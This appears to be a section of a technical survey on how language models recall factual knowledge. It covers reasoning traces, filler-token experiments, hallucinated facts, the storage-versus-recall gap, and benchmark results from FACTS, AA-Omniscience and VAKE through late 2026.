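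### Invented worlds and memorised news (2026)

Zhang and colleagues argue that ZeroSearch is often insufficient for training agents on long tasks. SearchGym still uses model-written documents, but it creates them in advance, as a fixed collection describing 3,600 invented people, organisations and other entities. The agent searches this collection with an ordinary retriever and cannot answer from memory, because the entities don't exist. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) also trains search agents in fictional worlds.

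With the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, SearchGym averaged 58.6 on seven real datasets, compared with 39.9 for ZeroSearch. A language model marked the answers, so these figures aren't comparable with the EM scores above. Search-R1 scored 39.7 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and 52.6 with another, so choices other than the source of the search results can make a large difference. The SearchGym paper's comparison for Llama is unreliable because its ZeroSearch scores are identical to the EM scores in the ZeroSearch paper, while its SearchGym scores come from the more lenient marking by a language model.

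Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, stayed closer to self-search but first gave the model new material to recall. They added a part to a Qwen3 model's network and trained it on about 170,000 news articles from June and July 2025. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out the relevant fragment before answering. Unlike SSRL's reward, theirs also checks how closely the fragment matches the original article. Without that check, accuracy on the English questions fell from 35.1% to 32.2%.

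The same 8-billion-parameter model without the news training scored 33.8% when it read the top search result and 39.5% with a stronger search system that reranked the results. With 14 billion parameters, RING scored 41.2%, compared with 38.3% for the stronger search system. Oddly, both retrieval systems did worse with the larger model than with the smaller one, which makes RING's lead less convincing. Xu and colleagues warn that the model may distort what it memorised, so a fragment that looks like a quotation from an article may not be one.

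## Recalled facts inside reasoning models, and memory against search today (2026)

SSRL and RING trained models to write out what they remember before answering. Many recent models already do something similar. Reasoning models write a long text, called a trace, before they answer. Their developers trained them to do this with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code. A question about who wrote a certain novel has no steps to work through, so the trace for such a question often consists of related facts and possible answers. It then works much like a generated passage, except that one model writes and uses it in a single run.

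### Reasoning on questions with nothing to work out

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues compared the same weights with and without a reasoning trace, using three models whose reasoning users can switch off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. The models answered 2,000 questions without search. Half came from *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of difficult questions that Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA and corrected. The other half came from EntityQuestions and asked for a product's maker, an artist's record label, a book's author or a person's spouse.

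With up to 100 answers per question, reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets. For Qwen3 on SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of k. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k, but accuracy with a single answer improved too. The weaker models gained the most in relative terms.

The gain doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions involve a single fact, and the more complex ones did not clearly benefit more. But there were few complex questions, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

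### Meaningless filler

GenRead and RECITE left open whether a passage helps through its content or just by giving the model more computation before it answers. To separate the two, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from that.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one answer per question | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
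|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Filler as long as the trace | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

A model might do better with reasoning on because its training used that mode more often. To check this, the researchers also tried a short filler, with the sentence written just once and reasoning on. The long filler did better than the short one, so the extra computation must have helped. For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini answered 2019 with reasoning off, also got the year wrong with the short filler, and correctly answered 2018 with the long one. Its real trace for this question contained only a rewording of the question and a plan to search the web.

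More filler is not always better. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse.

In the table, filler appears to account for about three quarters of the gain from reasoning on SimpleQA Verified and nearly nine tenths on EntityQuestions. These shares are approximate because the figures for ordinary reasoning leave out 2.5% to 4% of the questions. They are still in tension with the paper's conclusion that recalled facts drive most of the gain, which rests on pass@k over many attempts, where filler fell further behind. Extra computation seems to explain most of the improvement in a single answer, while recalled facts seem to matter more for producing answers the model would otherwise almost never give.

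### The tenth king of Nepal

The next experiment tested the content of the traces. Another model extracted the facts from each trace and removed any that repeated the question, gave away the correct answer, or gave away the answer Gemini had chosen. Gemini then answered the question again with reasoning off and the remaining facts in its prompt. For comparison, it also answered with filler of the same length in place of the facts.

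The facts helped more than the filler on both datasets. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, its trace listed the kings in order, and the filter removed the statement about the tenth. When given the first nine kings, Gemini correctly named Birendra, but with filler it named the seventh king. RECITE's example of the decimals of π works the same way.

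The filter kept statements that mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question, so the prompt sometimes still contained the answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with every mention of the answer removed. The facts then helped less, but still helped more than filler.

They also replaced the trace with the list of facts, keeping reasoning on. On EntityQuestions, this worked as well as the full trace and used far less computation to produce the answer. It didn't reduce the total computation, because the model had to write the full trace before the facts could be extracted.

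### False facts in the trace

A model that recalls its own background facts can also invent them. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 traces per question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact separately with web search. They checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all 20. They classed a trace as clean if all its facts were correct and as hallucinated if at least one was false. They discarded traces with no facts or with facts that the search could not confirm or refute.

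On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

These differences exaggerate the harm done by false facts, because a hard question makes both a false fact and a wrong answer more likely. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten clean and ten hallucinated traces. They plotted each question's accuracy after hallucinated traces against its accuracy after clean traces. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line would have a slope of about 1. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

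If those lines pass through the origin, accuracy was 14% to 16% lower after a hallucinated trace. In the first comparison it was 36% lower on SimpleQA Verified and 55% lower on EntityQuestions, so question difficulty explains much of that gap. The remaining gap may be partly a statistical artefact, because some of the accuracies were calculated from only ten traces, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect.

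This comparison is observational, since nobody changed a fact and checked whether the answer changed. In some attempts, the model may start from the wrong person, and that mistake would then cause both the false fact and the wrong answer. A stronger test would replace one true fact in a trace with a false one and leave everything else alone.

### Choosing traces with correct facts

Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy would improve if a system answered only from good traces. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy rose from 27.9% with all traces to 30.2% with traces that stated any facts, and to 31.3% with traces whose facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions, the corresponding figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%.

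So much of the improvement came from preferring traces that contain facts at all, which requires no fact-checking. Verifying the facts by web search added only 1.1 and 1.4 points. A system that can search the web could look up the answer instead, probably with fewer searches. The researchers suggest using these checks during training to reward models for traces with correct facts. The finished model could then work without search, but they did not test this.

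### Stored but not recalled

Reasoning can bring out a fact only if the weights contain it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models fail because a fact is missing and how often they fail to recall a fact they have stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each in two ways:

- **Storage.** The model receives the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and completes the sentence or answers a question about it. The fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either task in more than half of its attempts. Reasoning is off.
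- **Recall.** The model answers four questions without the text. Two ask about the fact in the direction Wikipedia states it, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. The other two reverse it and ask which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The model must get all four right in more than half of its attempts.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% with reasoning off, and 11% or 12% with it on.

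Reasoning let reasoning-trained models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. This fits the idea that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts in its weights, and that a passage with no new information can help by making a stored fact easier to recall.

The results suggest that models may do poorly on rare subjects because they fail to recall facts they have stored. When GPT-3 did poorly on such subjects in PopQA, the natural explanation was that it had never learned the facts. But Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. Of the stored facts, it directly recalled 84.6% for the popular pages and only 63.3% for the unpopular ones. Reasoning added 11.3 points for the popular pages and 20.1 for the unpopular ones.

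Smaller models still lack many of the facts. Google's Gemma 3 was missing 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. In larger models, a larger share of the errors came from failing to recall facts they had stored.

The test for recall is stricter than the test for storage, which probably makes the gap between them look larger than it is. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model succeeds on all four questions. A hundred words of context may also let a model guess a fact it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. All the facts come from Wikipedia, so the 95% to 98% figure is weak evidence about facts found only in specialist or local sources.

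Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) showed in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* that search can help a model even when the retrieved document was in its training data. They tested Pythia, an older model with 12 billion parameters and public training data, on 11,266 questions from TriviaQA. For about 95% of the questions, they found a document in the training data that contained the answer. Pythia still answered more accurately when the prompt included a document from that data.

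### Training models to recall better

If recall is the weak point, training might improve it without adding facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. This raised accuracy on TriviaQA and NQ by an average of only 0.8 points. GPT-5.2 went from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 58.1% on NQ. Ma and Hewitt had expected the cue to help with recall but not with mathematics, where models have had more training in reasoning. Three models fit that pattern, but GPT-5.2 also improved at mathematics.

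They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions. The reward was 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer that contained the accepted one and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for the wrong format. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning trace.

| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | NQ | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
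| EM before training | 36.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| EM after training | 63.6 | 18.2 | 17.0 | 3.3 |
| Lenient score before training | 60.1 | 30.7 | 25.5 | 3.5 |
| Lenient score after training | 70.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 | 4.1 |

For the lenient score, another model picks out the answer, which counts as correct if it contains an accepted one. This score rose much less than EM, so much of the EM gain came from wording. The improvement on TriviaQA may also come partly from test questions that resemble training questions. The smaller gains on NQ and HotpotQA are better evidence of improved recall. On SimpleQA the lenient score rose by only 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant, so this kind of training evidently does little for obscure facts in a model of this size.

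It isn't clear that the model learned to reason better. Its traces grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and in many of the newly correct cases it stated the right answer earlier. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to single-fact questions that the model must answer directly, without a trace. It argues that this also helps the model recall knowledge stored in its parameters. If so, recall can improve without the model writing anything before its answer.

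### Two tests of memory and search

Google's FACTS benchmark measures both memory and search. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe how they built the two parts.

The Parametric part has 2,104 questions about single facts that interest many users, such as who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. All the answers are in Wikipedia. To keep the test hard, the developers kept only questions that five open models had all answered incorrectly from memory.

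The Search part has 1,884 questions, most of which combine several facts. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. The developers removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave.

The table gives results from December 2025 for four of the 15 models. "Declined" is the share of questions a model did not try to answer, and "right if tried" is its accuracy on the rest.

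| Model | Memory, right | Memory, declined | Memory, right if tried | Search, right | Search, declined | Search, right if tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 4.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 14.0 | 35.5 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 67.9 | 22.5 | 87.5 |

The memory and search parts use different questions, which the developers filtered differently, so subtracting a model's memory score from its search score does not measure the benefit of search. That would require testing the same questions with and without search. Across all 15 models, memory scores ranged from about 16% to 76% and search scores from 60% to 84%. With search, small models came much closer to large ones, and Claude Opus 4.5, which did poorly from memory, was slightly more accurate than Gemini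 3 Pro on the questions it tried.

The benchmark's design may partly explain Gemini's lead. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the Parametric answers, and the developers kept only questions whose answers it had found support for in Wikipedia. But three people then checked each answer, and a mixed panel of models from three companies ranked the systems in the same order as Gemini did alone.

By March 2026, the highest scores had risen only slightly. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both parts, with 78.9% from memory and 85.6% with search.

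### Accuracy and false answers in late 2026

More recent scores for memory alone come from AA-Omniscience, the testing company Artificial Analysis' set of factual questions in business, law, health, software and other fields. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8. In a later snapshot, GPT-6 Astra is first with 44.

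In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from *AA-Omniscience* that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. However, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, answering 68% of questions correctly.

The hallucination rate explains the difference in order. It is the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not get right. If c is the share of right answers and w the share of wrong ones, then

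net score = c − w

hallucination rate = w / (1 − c)

For Fable 5.1, a c of 68% and a net score of 46 imply a w of about 22%. Its hallucination rate is therefore around 69%, so when it lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Carbon's published hallucination rate of 11% and net score of 54 imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% incorrectly. It declined or only partly answered more than a third of them.

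Declining more questions does not always improve a model's score. Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, has a hallucination rate of 4%, which is lower than Gemini 4 Carbon's, although *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it can have answered at most about half the questions correctly.

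How often a model declines to answer varies by model and also depends on the prompt. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, which covers the research group's own runs of that test, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction describing the test as a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it retested. Low scores from memory can therefore reflect caution as well as missing knowledge.

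This matters for generated passages because a model that would decline to answer a direct question may still write a passage when asked for one. Astute RAG's prompt lets the model decline, but these benchmarks do not measure how often the newest models would do so.

### Is a separate passage still useful?

The most direct test of this question used small models. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained a model to write missing facts as a separate step. Their method, VAKE, has two stages:

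1. **Priming.** The model receives a question and up to ten retrieved facts, each a short statement linking two things. The researchers remove any fact that contains the answer. The model adds facts from memory, and an untrained copy answers from the combined list. The model earns a reward if that answer is right.
2. **Reasoning.** The same model continues training, but now reasons and answers by itself without adding facts to the list.

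A language model rated more than 80% of the added facts as correct, useful and not deducible from the retrieved ones. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3 8B, with the first column averaged over HotpotQA and two other multi-step datasets.

| Method | Multi-step | Bamboogle | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 26.4 | 14.4 | 30.8 | 50.9 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3's own reasoning | 26.1 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 60.1 | 22.3 |
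| Recitation, as in RECITE | 30.9 | 33.6 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 32.3 | 40.8 | 34.1 | 61.2 | 22.4 |
| VAKE, writing facts first | 34.9 | 36.0 | 34.4 | 61.0 | 22.2 |
| VAKE, reasoning directly | 34.5 | 43.2 | 37.4 | 62.3 | 22.5 |

Recitation beat the model's own reasoning on the multi-step average and on NQ, but not on the other three datasets. After both stages of training, recitation was slightly better than direct reasoning on the multi-step questions the model had trained for, and worse on all four other datasets. It therefore seems more useful as a training exercise than as a permanent step. Gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were about two to three points on most of the datasets, but almost zero on PopQA, whose subjects are often obscure. Every method also received the retrieved facts, so the results don't measure memory alone.

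None of these experiments shows that a separate passage-writing step improves the leading models of late 2026. Gekhman and colleagues found that a list of recalled facts helps Gemini 2.5 Flash when its reasoning is off, but the list came from a trace the model had already written with reasoning on. A newer model that recalls such facts in its trace would probably gain little from writing them again in a separate passage. A test of this would compare the same model on the same questions with and without the extra passage, using an equal number of tokens in both conditions.
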